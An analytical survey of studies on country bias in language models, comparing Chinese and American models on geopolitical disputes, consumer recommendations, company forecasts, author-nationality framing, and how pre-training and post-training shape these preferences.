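A refusal doesn't fit naturally on a scale from pro-Chinese to pro-American. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. The original study sent refusals to the judges, who usually preferred the answer the model gave in the other language. The two audits instead drop a question if the model refused it in either language.

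Counting refusals as losses, rather than excluding them, can reverse a result. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions in Chinese and none in English, and its Chinese answer is more favourable than its English one on 48 of the remaining 80. If refusals count as losses, the Chinese answers win 48% of the comparisons, and the model seems slightly more favourable in English. If refusals are excluded, the Chinese answers win 60%, and the model seems more favourable in Chinese.

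Dropping refusals is reasonable if a model refuses for reasons unrelated to the country, such as a policy against discussing politicians, but misleading if it refuses specifically when a full answer would embarrass Beijing. The Chinese models that Lim and Röttger tested refused 21% of requests about Chinese foreign surveillance and 14% of those about Chinese cyber-espionage, while the American models refused no more than 2% of either. Lim and Röttger kept refusals as a separate category, so some of the differences they measured on these issues reflect whether the models were willing to write at all.

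Guey and colleagues score a refusal to take sides as zero, which makes ByteDance's Seed look more moderate than it is. Seed avoided taking a side in 58% of its answers, and its average position across all answers was −0.72. In the answers where it took a side, its average was −1.70, further towards China than DeepSeek's. On Taiwan and Xinjiang, Seed almost never took a side in English and almost always took China's in Mandarin.

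Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) handle refusals more informatively in *Poli-Bias*. They describe a violation of international law, swap the aggressor and the target, and compare a model's two analyses. They count a refusal as unequal treatment only if the model refuses one version but not the other, and they also report results for pairs in which the model engaged with both. For some models, much of the unequal treatment came from refusing the task or rejecting its premise when a particular country was the aggressor.

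Most of these studies also use a language model as judge, and that model may have its own country preferences. Guey and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which was also the most pro-American model in their test. But fewer than 8% of the answers needed a judge, and a Chinese model gave the same label to 98% of those. In a deliberately difficult sample of 150 answers, a human chose the opposite side from GPT-4o-mini only seven times.

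A judge model's country of origin doesn't predict how well it performs. Lim and Röttger tested six models on 500 texts that people had labelled. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a score of 0.81 out of 1, but Qwen3, a Chinese model, scored higher (0.75) than xAI's Grok 3 mini (0.68). Qwen3 also had higher recall than Grok 3 mini on the English texts alone.

 On F1, the overall accuracy score that Lim and Röttger used to choose their judge, Grok did better in English and Qwen3 in Chinese.

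Agreement between an American and a Chinese judge model is reassuring but not conclusive, because both may have learned the same preference from the same web text. Abboud and colleagues had Claude and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 score the analyses, then had both rescore some of them with the country names hidden. The scores changed little, so the judges' own country preferences can't explain much of the result.

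### Historical disputes as a contrary case

Some results don't fit the pattern of Chinese models siding with China. *Uncovering Geopolitical Bias in Large Language Models* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025), the website for a study of historical events, reports that Qwen2.5 72B preferred the American account in 50% of cases and the Chinese account in 21% when prompted in Chinese. When prompted in English, it chose the American account in only 31% of cases and more often called the two accounts equally correct. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, moved towards the Chinese account when prompted in Chinese.

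There were only 14 events, so the 50% and 21% are seven events and three. If Qwen had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

The materials may also have favoured the American accounts. Salnikov and colleagues wrote some of the accounts with the help of language models and used Google Translate for the Chinese versions. Qwen was therefore given text translated from English, which may not resemble the way Chinese sources describe these events. The order of the accounts is a less likely cause. The American account came first in this comparison, but Qwen also preferred American accounts when they came second, after British or Soviet ones.

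The basic test doesn't identify each account's country. When the researchers added the countries in English, Qwen called the accounts equally correct 62% of the time. When they labeled each account with the wrong country, it called both incorrect 67% of the time. Qwen evidently responds to the match between a country and its usual arguments, and preferring the content of an American account differs from preferring the United States.

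In English, Qwen's choices changed sharply when Salnikov and colleagues told it to answer as a Chinese patriot. It chose the Chinese account 93% of the time and never chose the American one. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, both American, also chose the Chinese account more than 90% of the time. The models can all recognize the Chinese position, so Qwen's default answers don't reflect ignorance of it. In Chinese, the same instruction raised Qwen's share of Chinese accounts only to 57%.

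*PowerBench* provides a stronger contrary case. In it, American and Chinese models were both more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. The effect was small, and the requests concerned people and organizations in invented situations. Neither government has an official position on such situations, which may be why the developer's country mattered much less than it did for Taiwan or Xinjiang.

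## Recommendations and judgements of authors from different countries

DeepSeek leaned further towards China in political disputes than any other model that Guey and colleagues tested. But when users ask it to suggest a laptop or a university, its answers look much more like those of American models.

### Brands, universities and weekend trips

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) reports how DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 2,070 consumer questions in March 2025. The test, ChoiceEval, covers ten topics and nine types of user, such as people who are on a tight budget or care about the environment. GPT-4o wrote 23 questions for each combination of topic and user type. The researchers asked each question in a new chat, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

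The models answered in free text. GPT-4o read each answer five times, extracting five recommendations each time, and the five most frequent formed the final list. A person then merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France", and a manual check of 15 questions per topic found no errors.

When the researchers asked which airlines have the best reputation for punctuality, GPT-4o's top five were three American airlines and two Japanese ones. To measure such a lean across many answers, Rienecker and colleagues count the American and Asian entries in all the lists for one type of user:

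log ratio = ln( (American entries + 0.5) / (Asian entries + 0.5) )

A score of zero means equal numbers of American and Asian entries, and a positive score means more American ones. Adding 0.5 to each count avoids division by zero. The airline answer alone would score ln(3.5 / 2.5) = 0.34. DeepSeek's average for electric cars over the nine types of user is 0.75. Since e^0.75 is about 2.1, American makes appear roughly twice as often as Asian ones. The comparison with Europe works the same way.

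| Topic | GPT-4o, US against Asia | Gemini, US against Asia | DeepSeek, US against Asia | DeepSeek, US against Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 0.88 | 1.47 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Hotel chains | 2.41 | 2.54 | 1.86 | 1.20 |
| Laptops | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 4.02 |
| Running shoes | 1.98 | 1.91 | 2.21 | 1.11 |
| Smartphones | −0.36 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 1.41 |
| Telecom services | 4.94 | 3.57 | 3.12 | 1.57 |
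| Universities | 4.96 | 3.74 | 4.94 | 2.58 |
| Weekend cities | 2.73 | 3.86 | 0.31 | −1.00 |

DeepSeek favoured American entries over Asian ones on six of the eight topics and showed no significant preference between them on the other two. The main exception to its preference for American entries was weekend trips, for which it suggested European cities about 2.7 times as often as American ones.

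Rienecker and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek is more balanced than the American models. In the comparison with Asia, this conclusion depends largely on one topic, weekend trips. On the other seven topics, DeepSeek averages 1.91, Gemini 1.90 and GPT-4o 2.22.

The Asian entries include Japanese and Korean brands, so they don't measure a preference for China specifically, and no single Asian country appeared often enough for a separate comparison. The models' favourites are limited evidence about China. Gemini's most frequent laptop brand was Lenovo, a Chinese company, while DeepSeek's was Dell. DeepSeek also included Tesla in 89% of its answers about electric cars, and it had no Chinese favourite on any of the ten topics.

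DeepSeek's score of 4.94 for universities corresponds to about 140 American entries for every Asian one, almost the same as GPT-4o's ratio. Both figures depend heavily on the counting rules. Rienecker and colleagues drop any entry that appears in fewer than 5% of a topic's answers, so a model could recommend the same Asian university in ten of its 207 answers and it would not be counted. The 23 questions for each type of user give at most 115 entries. With 69 American universities and no Asian ones, the score is ln(69.5 / 0.5) = 4.93. With one Asian entry, the score could not exceed about 4.3, even if the other 114 were American.

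The two models score nearly the same because hardly any Asian university passed the threshold for either. The comparison with Europe is more informative. DeepSeek listed American universities about 13 times as often as European ones, and GPT-4o about 9 times.

Rienecker and colleagues checked the models' lopsided lists against outside data, since such lists could be fair if American companies and universities really did dominate. Most of the universities in the models' top tens were American, while the top ten of the 2025 QS university ranking contains five European universities, four American and one Asian. All three models recommended Tesla most often, although China's BYD sells more electric cars than any other company.

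The checks for the other topics are weaker. The running shoe check uses a list of the largest footwear companies by revenue, whatever shoes they sell. The weekend trip check uses a ranking of the cities with the most international visitors. Eight of the top ten are in Asia, but few Europeans or Americans fly to Asia for a weekend.

The models may also have tailored their recommendations to where the user seemed to live. DeepSeek recommended Verizon in 86% of its answers about telecom services, which is little use to anyone outside the United States. The researchers asked in English from Sweden and gave no personal details, so a model might well have answered as if the user were American. This could explain the telecom results without any preference for the United States. It is less convincing for universities, which recruit students from all over the world.

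ChoiceEval's questions were all in English, so its results don't show what DeepSeek recommends to people in China. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored Beijing's Tsinghua University 10 out of 10 when asked in Chinese and 7 out of 10 when asked in English. This is one case from an old model, but it shows that the language of a question can affect recommendations as well as political answers.

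The shared-web explanation predicts that a Chinese model will favour American brands and universities, since the English-language web contains so much text about them. This preference is only weak evidence against the post-training explanation, because Chinese rules give developers little reason to make a model recommend a Chinese brand such as BYD.

This preference may also shrink when a model has facts about the products. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models choose favoured brands almost every time when the products are otherwise identical, but the advantage disappears as soon as the products differ in quality. ChoiceEval's questions contain no product details, so it measures what models suggest by default.

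### Forecasts for Chinese and American companies

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) used investment forecasts to test more directly how models treat Chinese companies. For each of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 forecast the share price and earnings per share six months ahead and wrote a short description of the business.

ChatGPT was the more optimistic of the two. Its price forecasts were 2.4 yuan higher on average, or about 12.5% of the average share price, and its earnings forecasts and descriptions were also more positive. Its average errors were also larger, by about 12% for prices and 68% for earnings. Wang, Cao and Yi (2026) report in their slides for *When LLMs Go Abroad* that Chinese share prices rose over those six months. If anything, that rise should have helped the more optimistic model.

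The two models' forecasts for 5,844 American companies did not differ significantly. ChatGPT is therefore not more optimistic about companies in general, and DeepSeek's forecasts show no sign of bias in favour of Chinese companies.

Cao and colleagues trace the gap to news that ChatGPT lacked. Over two years, Chinese outlets published an average of 26.9 articles about each Chinese company, 14.6 of them negative. The American sources published 1.7, of which 0.8 were negative. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which China's securities regulator criticised a company in Hubei for improper accounting. Many Chinese articles covered the violations, but a search of Google News found only one generic article, which didn't mention them.

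The researchers then added summaries of the Chinese news to the prompts. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan, and the gap between the models was no longer significant. DeepSeek's forecasts moved by only 0.002 yuan on average. Cao and colleagues infer that DeepSeek already had the information. That is plausible, but its forecasts would also have barely moved if it did not use the added text.

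Other comparisons support the explanation based on missing news:

- The gap in price forecasts was about 30% smaller for Chinese companies that also list their shares in the United States, where they get more coverage in English.
- Letting both models search the web cut the gap by 78%.
- Asking in Mandarin cut it by only about a third, so the language of the prompt explains less than the missing news does.
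- ChatGPT was more pessimistic than DeepSeek about companies whose good news had appeared only in Chinese sources.

The last result is evidence against a general bias toward Chinese companies in ChatGPT, and so is a test with 100 invented companies that the researchers gave Chinese-sounding names. ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's forecasts for these companies did not differ significantly, so a Chinese name alone evidently doesn't make ChatGPT's forecasts more optimistic than DeepSeek's.

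Zhang (2026), who discussed *When LLMs Go Abroad* at a conference, questions whether the models' forecasts for real companies depend much on knowledge of those companies, since the models can also produce forecasts for companies that don't exist. He also calculates that DeepSeek's average price error was 8.8 yuan, more than 40% of the average forecast, so even the more accurate model was a poor forecaster. The study covers only one model per country and one forecast date, and Zhang suggests adding more of both.

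If the news explanation is right, the study supports a version of the training-text explanation in which Chinese text makes a model less favourable to Chinese companies. Chinese coverage of these companies was more negative than positive, and the model that presumably learned more from it was less optimistic. The Chinese press can report an accounting scandal in Hubei much more freely than it can criticise policy in Xinjiang, so more Chinese text could make a model harsher on Chinese companies and gentler on the Chinese government.

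### The same text with a different author

A model may also judge a text differently if it knows the author's nationality. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 50 statements each on 24 contested topics, including vaccine mandates, press freedom and the war in Ukraine. The models were DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large.

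Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements on a scale from 0 to 1. It rated every statement ten times, with a different description of the author each time. One version gave no information about the author. Other versions described the author as "a person", as a person from China, the United States or France, or as a language model. Because the text stayed the same, any consistent change in the rating must come from the description of the author.

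Without a label, agreement was above 90% on average. When the label named a person from China, all four models agreed less, and DeepSeek's agreement fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points. The drop was much larger on the three topics in international politics, which were Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza:

| Model | Change in agreement on international politics with a Chinese author |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | −24.4 points |
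| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

The effect is more concentrated than these averages show. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23 points on Ukraine and rose by 1 point on Gaza, which implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan. Taiwan, one of the 24 topics, accounts for about a third of DeepSeek's overall drop.

The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* presents its result as a strong bias against Chinese authors, but the models' explanations suggest a narrower effect. DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to a person from China. It reasoned that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. DeepSeek seems to have rated how well the statement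 matched the views it expected from the author.

Grok 2 similarly gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 0.95 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was a person from the United States, because the proposal didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale also favour this explanation, and suggest the expectations could come from training text or post-training.

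The choice of statements probably makes the Chinese label look worse. Models wrote all of the statements, and even DeepSeek's often departed from Chinese policy, so they often did not fit a Chinese author. Testing statements that defend Beijing's position would help to show whether the cause is prejudice against Chinese people or an expectation about their views. Prejudice should also lower agreement with these statements when they are attributed to a Chinese author, while an expectation about Chinese views should raise it.

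Germani and Spitale also argue that the high agreement without labels counts against the idea that models have opposing national outlooks. But they didn't include reversed versions of the statements, so some of the agreement may reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. The models also disagreed on Taiwan, where DeepSeek's agreement with unlabelled statements averaged 92% for its own and only 56% for Grok's.

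The study gives reason for caution about using a model to grade essays, but it didn't test grading directly, because the models rated their agreement and not the quality of the writing. The risk seems to depend on the subject. Germani and Spitale saw no bias against Chinese authors on environmental topics, so a Chinese student's nationality would probably affect the grade less for an essay on climate policy than for one on Taiwan.

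## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

The studies of disputes, brands and authors tested finished assistants, whose answers combine the effects of pre-training and post-training. To separate the two, Bladon and Bent compared seven assistants with their base models. An assistant and its base model share their pre-training, so a difference between them must come from post-training or from how each version handles the test.

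Four of the model families are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Zhipu's GLM 4, Baichuan 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. The other three are Western: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral 7B, which comes from France.

### How the test scores a preference

The 79 scenarios cover 13 types of incident, including border skirmishes, cyberattacks, trade coercion and espionage. Bladon and Bent filled the blanks with eight countries (Australia, Canada, China, France, Indonesia, Japan, the United States and Venezuela), which form 28 pairs. They ran the test in English, French and Chinese. Each scenario has to make sense with the countries swapped, so the set leaves out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese developers' preferences are probably strongest.

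The researchers don't need a written answer. They read the probabilities that a model gives to A and B as the next piece of text, convert them to log-odds and average over both orders of the countries. Suppose a model favours China by 2 points and the letter A by 1:

China listed as A: 2 + 1 = 3

China listed as B: 2 − 1 = 1

average: (3 + 1) / 2 = 2

The average keeps the preference for China and removes the habit of choosing A.

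A model with a real preference should also reverse its choice when asked which country acted *less* justifiably. Bladon and Bent kept only the 31 scenarios in which the choice reversed in at least 70% of the 42 model-language combinations.

This filter uses the models' own answers to select the scenarios, which could exaggerate the results, but changing the threshold has little effect on them. With a threshold of 50%, 75 scenarios remain and all the reported effects keep their direction. With 90%, only 18 remain, and the Qwen assistant's score rises slightly, from +2.91 to +3.05.

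Some assistants don't begin their answers with a letter. GLM always starts with a line break, and Yi often starts with a bracket. For these two, the researchers supplied the opening character and then read the probabilities of A and B. Before this correction, post-training seemed to move Yi towards China, but the corrected results showed that it moved Yi away.

### What post-training changed

These are the scores for China in English. A positive score means the model favours China over the other seven countries on average. The base scores and shifts for the Western models are derived from the published averages and ranges, so those for Llama and Gemma are approximate.

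| Model | Base model | Assistant | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 (United States) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 (United States) | about −0.3 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B (France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

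Qwen changed most. Its base model would choose China 46% of the time and its assistant 95%. The odds of choosing China rose about 21-fold (e^3.06 ≈ 21). The abstract reports an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the assistant's odds (e^2.91 ≈ 18), and the base model started slightly below even odds.

Qwen is also the only assistant that clearly favours China. Baichuan's +0.17 is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and GLM moved a long way but ended just below zero. Yi moved slightly against China. All three Western models also moved against China, Mistral the furthest.

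Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near neutral. The exception, GLM's base model, had much stronger country preferences. Post-training reduced GLM's preferences but increased those of every other family. Zhipu may have trained the model it released as a base partly on instructions and answers. If so, GLM's base score already includes some of the effect of post-training that the comparison is supposed to isolate.

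"Near neutral" also understates the lean of Mistral's base model, whose score of −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. That score is hardly usable, though, because the model would almost never answer A or B, which had a combined probability of only 0.04%.

### The difference between the two groups

Post-training could change every model's score for China in the same way, for example by making models more cautious about certain governments. A difference in differences removes such a common change. It takes the average shift in one group and subtracts the average shift in the other:

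Chinese models: (3.06 + 1.36 + 0.42 − 0.25) / 4 = +1.15

Western models: (−2.04 − 0.72 − 0.77) / 3 = −1.18

difference: 1.15 − (−1.18) = 2.33

Post-training thus moved the Chinese models towards China by 2.3 points relative to the Western ones, which multiplies the odds by about 10. How much of this remains depends on which families we trust:

| Families included | Chinese shift | Western shift | Difference |
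|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | +1.15 | −1.18 | 2.3 |
| Without Qwen | +0.51 | −1.18 | 1.7 |
| Without GLM and Mistral | +1.08 | −0.75 | 1.8 |
| Without Qwen, GLM and Mistral | +0.09 | −0.75 | 0.8 |

Without Qwen, the average shift among Chinese models falls by more than half, and most of the remaining difference between Chinese and Western models comes from Western models becoming less favorable to China. If we also exclude the two families with doubtful base scores, the shift among Chinese models falls to almost nothing.

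Six of the seven families moved in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125), so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but that result depends on GLM and Mistral. Without them, p is about 0.17.

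The order of the shifts is more persuasive than the count. Every Chinese model, including Yi, the supposed counterexample, moved further towards China, or less far away from it, than every Western model did. If the developer's country made no difference, all four Chinese models would rank above all three Western models only once in 35 times. This is still modest evidence, since there are only seven families, and it also relies on the doubtful base scores.

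The Western shifts are not clear evidence of home bias. The Western assistants disfavoured China most when it was paired with Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least when it was paired with the United States, so a preference for America doesn't seem to explain why Llama and Gemma moved against China. Mistral, whose developer is French, disfavoured France when asked in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when asked in French (+0.45).

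*PowerBench*, in which American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction, gives another reason not to generalise.

### What Qwen's preference consists of

The Qwen assistant favours China over all seven other countries, but by very different amounts:

| Other country | Log-odds in favour of China | Probability of choosing China |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | +4.39 | 99% |
| United States | +4.34 | 99% |
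| France | +4.24 | 99% |
| Australia | +3.99 | 98% |
| Canada | +2.79 | 94% |
| Venezuela | +1.11 | 75% |
| Indonesia | +0.78 | 69% |

If these scores are consistent across pairs, Qwen should also favour Indonesia over the United States, by 4.34 − 0.78 = 3.56. Much of the apparent preference for China may therefore be a preference against the United States and its allies.

The other Chinese assistants don't share this pattern. Baichuan favours China only over Venezuela and Indonesia. Yi favours China over the United States (+1.43) and slightly over Japan (+0.28), but it favours Canada and France over China by more than 1.5 points each. Shared Chinese rules or a shared Chinese web would likely produce more similar results, so company practice probably matters a good deal.

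Qwen's preference for China is about as strong on politically sensitive subjects as on others. The four most politically charged types of incident average +3.10 and the others +3.09, though individual types range from +4.95 for sovereignty disputes to +0.54 for disputes over technology exports. The gap that Guey and colleagues found was widest on Taiwan and Xinjiang, whereas Qwen's scores here look like a general preference for China.

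The researchers repeated the test with eight invented countries to check whether the models were recalling facts about real ones. Four had names that suggest a language or culture, such as the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and the English-sounding Bretherland. The other four, such as Terluna, had names with no intended association. Qwen rated Zhaodong highest (+0.88) and Bretherland lowest (−1.03), while Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral.

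Zhaodong is an invented country, so Qwen's training data can't describe its foreign policy. The sound of a name is therefore enough to produce some preference. But Qwen's score for Zhaodong, +0.88, is less than a third of its score for China, so most of its preference for China may still depend on what it associates with the actual country. The published scores for invented countries cover only the post-trained models, so they don't show whether the base models already reacted to the names.

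Instructing Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible roughly halved its preference. On the question of which country acted more justifiably, its score fell from +3.09 to +1.37.

### Reasoning and prompt language

Having the assistants write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing changed the results more. Bladon and Bent collected 60 answers per model this way.

| Assistant | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
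|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| GLM 4 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Llama 3 | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.77 | −3.27 |

After reasoning, Qwen chose China about as often as the other country. It tended to pick option B, whichever country that was, and then argue for it, so its remaining preference showed only in the probabilities. Someone who asks Qwen to judge an incident and explain its verdict would therefore see much less favouritism than the main score suggests.

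The average gap between the Chinese and Western assistants was 2.1 points without reasoning and 2.2 with it, so reasoning affected the gap less than it affected Qwen's absolute preference for China. But the reasoning test did not include the base models, so it can't show when the gap arose.

Salnikov and colleagues found that Qwen preferred American accounts of historical events, which is compatible with these results. They used a Qwen model about ten times as large and accounts of real events, whereas Bladon and Bent's models chose between countries that differed only in name. A model may prefer the American account of a real event and still favor China when it has little information besides the countries' names.

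All seven *base* models moved towards China when the scenario was in Chinese, by 0.32 points on average. This favours the training-text explanation. The models had not been through post-training, except perhaps GLM's, so Chinese text in their pre-training data is a plausible cause. The shifts are small, though, and Anthropic's Claude translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. The wording of these translations could have moved every model in the same direction.

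The assistants moved by 0.52 points on average, but they differed widely, and the gap between 0.32 and 0.52 could easily be chance (p = 0.66). The paper's subtitle describes the bias as "Amplified by the Language of the Prompt". This is true of some assistants but not established for the group. Qwen is a clear exception. It favoured China less in Chinese than in English, and its score in French was lower still (+0.89).

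### Why a base model can look neutral

A base model that scores near zero may still have absorbed a view of China that it doesn't use when choosing between A and B. The argument that country preferences come from post-training therefore depends on how that score is interpreted.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey. Base models tended to choose particular letters, especially A. Averaging over different orders of the options left their answers almost evenly spread, whatever the question.

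One survey question was whether the person had given birth in the past year. Nearly everyone surveyed answered no, but a base model's averaged answer was close to half yes and half no. This doesn't show that the training text lacks information about how common births are. Bladon and Bent also average over the order of the options, so based on this research, we would expect a base model to get a neutral score whether or not it has a country preference.

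Bladon and Bent reply that the test can detect a preference in Qwen, because it finds a strong one in the assistant, but this shows only that the test works on the assistant. They also point out that Qwen's base model gives A and B a combined probability of 99.8%. This means the base model recognises the multiple-choice format, but it could still pick at random.

The base version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same answers to the two opposite questions, with a correlation of +0.91 across scenarios, so its answers evidently depended little on whether the question said "more" or "less". The researchers dropped DeepSeek for this reason, but they don't report the same correlation for the base models they kept. Another check would be to give the base models incidents in which one country is plainly at fault. If they couldn't identify that country, their neutrality about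 China would mean very little.

Small base models can fail even simpler tests of judgement. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), models scored real texts and, as a control, scrambled ones. Base models with 12 billion parameters could not reliably tell the two apart in any of three tasks. The study concludes that comparing a base model with the assistant mixes two effects of post-training, which makes the model a usable judge and may also add knowledge. Scoring a text is harder than choosing between two countries, but Bladon and Bent's models are even smaller, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

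The Western models' preferences could instead come from pre-training, with post-training only amplifying them. All seven base models lean at least slightly against China. If post-training only made models more decisive, multiplying their existing preferences by four, Mistral's score would go from −0.73 to −2.9, Gemma's from about −0.25 to −1.0 and Llama's from about −0.2 to −0.8. The actual post-trained versions scored −2.77, −1.01 and −0.96.

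Qwen's preference for China rose from slightly below zero in the base model to far above zero after post-training. Amplification can't explain that change of sign, so Alibaba's post-training created the preference, unless the base model already had a strong one that the measurements missed. Qwen is therefore much better evidence for the post-training explanation than the three Western models are, though it is only one model family.

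### Tests that don't require an answer

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the probability a model assigns to a sentence. This works equally well for base models and assistants, and it gives different results. For *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They inserted more than 180 country names into a standard answer to each question and ranked the countries by the probability each model assigned to the completed text.

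The nine models were all derived from Llama 2 or Mistral 7B. Models with the same base produced very similar rankings, even after different post-training. Ryan and colleagues conclude that when post-training doesn't cover a subject, the assistant keeps its base model's preferences.

This is the most direct evidence that country preferences don't come from post-training, but it has weaknesses. A model assigns a higher probability to a common country name than to a rare one, and post-training would hardly change that, so some of the stability may reflect how common the names are rather than preference. The study also included no Chinese model. Its results on flags may not extend to what Qwen writes about China, because Alibaba has reasons to train that, while developers have little reason to train a model's opinion of flags.

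Post-training did make a difference on another test, in which Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 opinion-poll questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's base model agreed with Americans 1.4 percentage points more than with Chinese respondents, and the gap was 3.1 points for its post-trained version. Like other surveys of values, this test measures resemblance to Americans, not a preference for the United States.

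Stereotypes about nationalities also seem to form early. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo 2, an open model whose developer releases many intermediate versions. It compared the probabilities the model assigned to paired sentences, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and another as full of diligent people. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, the overall preference for stereotypes formed in the first 7% of pre-training and then changed little, even in post-training.

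The researchers also tried asking questions, but the early versions often failed to give a valid answer even after seeing five examples. A test based on questions would therefore have missed the period when the stereotypes formed. These results don't contradict Qwen's shift, because a stereotype about Italians is different from a view on whether Italy was right to shoot down an aircraft.

### Whether annotators are the cause

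Even if post-training creates Qwen's preference, the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* claims more than the comparison supports. Post-training uses data too, and Bladon and Bent compare the model only before and after post-training, so they can't tell which stage of it matters. They also didn't examine who the annotators were or what instructions they followed.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models in two stages, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, and tracked the models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The first stage largely set these positions. The second stage changed the positions little when it used the usual sets of pairs, because the better and worse answers expressed much the same values. It could also change the positions when the researchers built pairs that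 differed in values.

The choice of example answers strongly affected the positions models took. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, increased the probability of a neutral position on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on another collection, Alpaca, left neutrality almost unchanged and increased support for immigration by 15 points. Models trained on WildChat were more neutral on other topics too, probably because GPT-3.5 often avoided taking sides. A country preference could likewise enter an assistant through another model's answers, without any annotator expressing it.

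Ryan and colleagues found a related case in Starling, a reward model (a model that scores answers during post-training). Although Starling learned from GPT-4's judgements rather than people's, its ranking of countries closely matched the opinions of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The assistant trained with Starling did not acquire this ranking, perhaps because its training contained few questions about countries.

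Where annotators do provide the ratings, their effect depends on the model trained on them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model rated versions of "freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one rated versions of "love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. The paper traced the difference to the base models. If country preferences behave in the same way, the same annotators could produce different preferences in assistants built on Chinese and American base models, and annotators and pretraining data would not be separate causes.

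### Following a preference through training

When developers release a model at several stages of training, researchers can see when a preference appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) uses such releases to study the preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones. The model reads a text in which a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request. The text stops just before the result, and the model predicts heads or tails. A neutral predictor should give each a probability of one half.

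Most base models did so, while most assistants predicted the side that led to the harmless task. In one version of OLMo 3.1, the preference was absent after training on example answers but appeared after training on pairs of better and worse chat answers. A related model went through the same stages without acquiring the preference. The answers in its pairs were ranked by the quality of their reasoning rather than by the assistant's conduct, so the content of the data seems to matter more than the training stage.

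Nguyen locates the main change at a different stage than Bhatia and colleagues do, but the two studies look at different preferences and use different data. We can't tell from either result which stage changed Qwen's view of China. A similar coin-flip test could include country preferences, for instance by having the coin decide which of two countries wins a dispute. A base model would not have to answer a question, but it might give heads and tails equal probability whatever its views.

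Researchers would also need to test larger models. Results from Abboud and colleagues hint that Qwen remains unusual at a much larger scale. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 122 and 397 billion parameters, treated the two sides of a conflict more unequally when China was involved. Their scores for unequal treatment were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher in those conflicts than in others, while the difference for every other model was at most 0.55. The scores don't show whether the models favoured China, and without scores for the base models, it's unclear whether the unequal treatment began in pretraining or post-training.

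Training different base models on the same data would separate the two causes more directly. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They trained each of two base models on each of two sets of example answers, repeating every combination with three random seeds. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same example answers.

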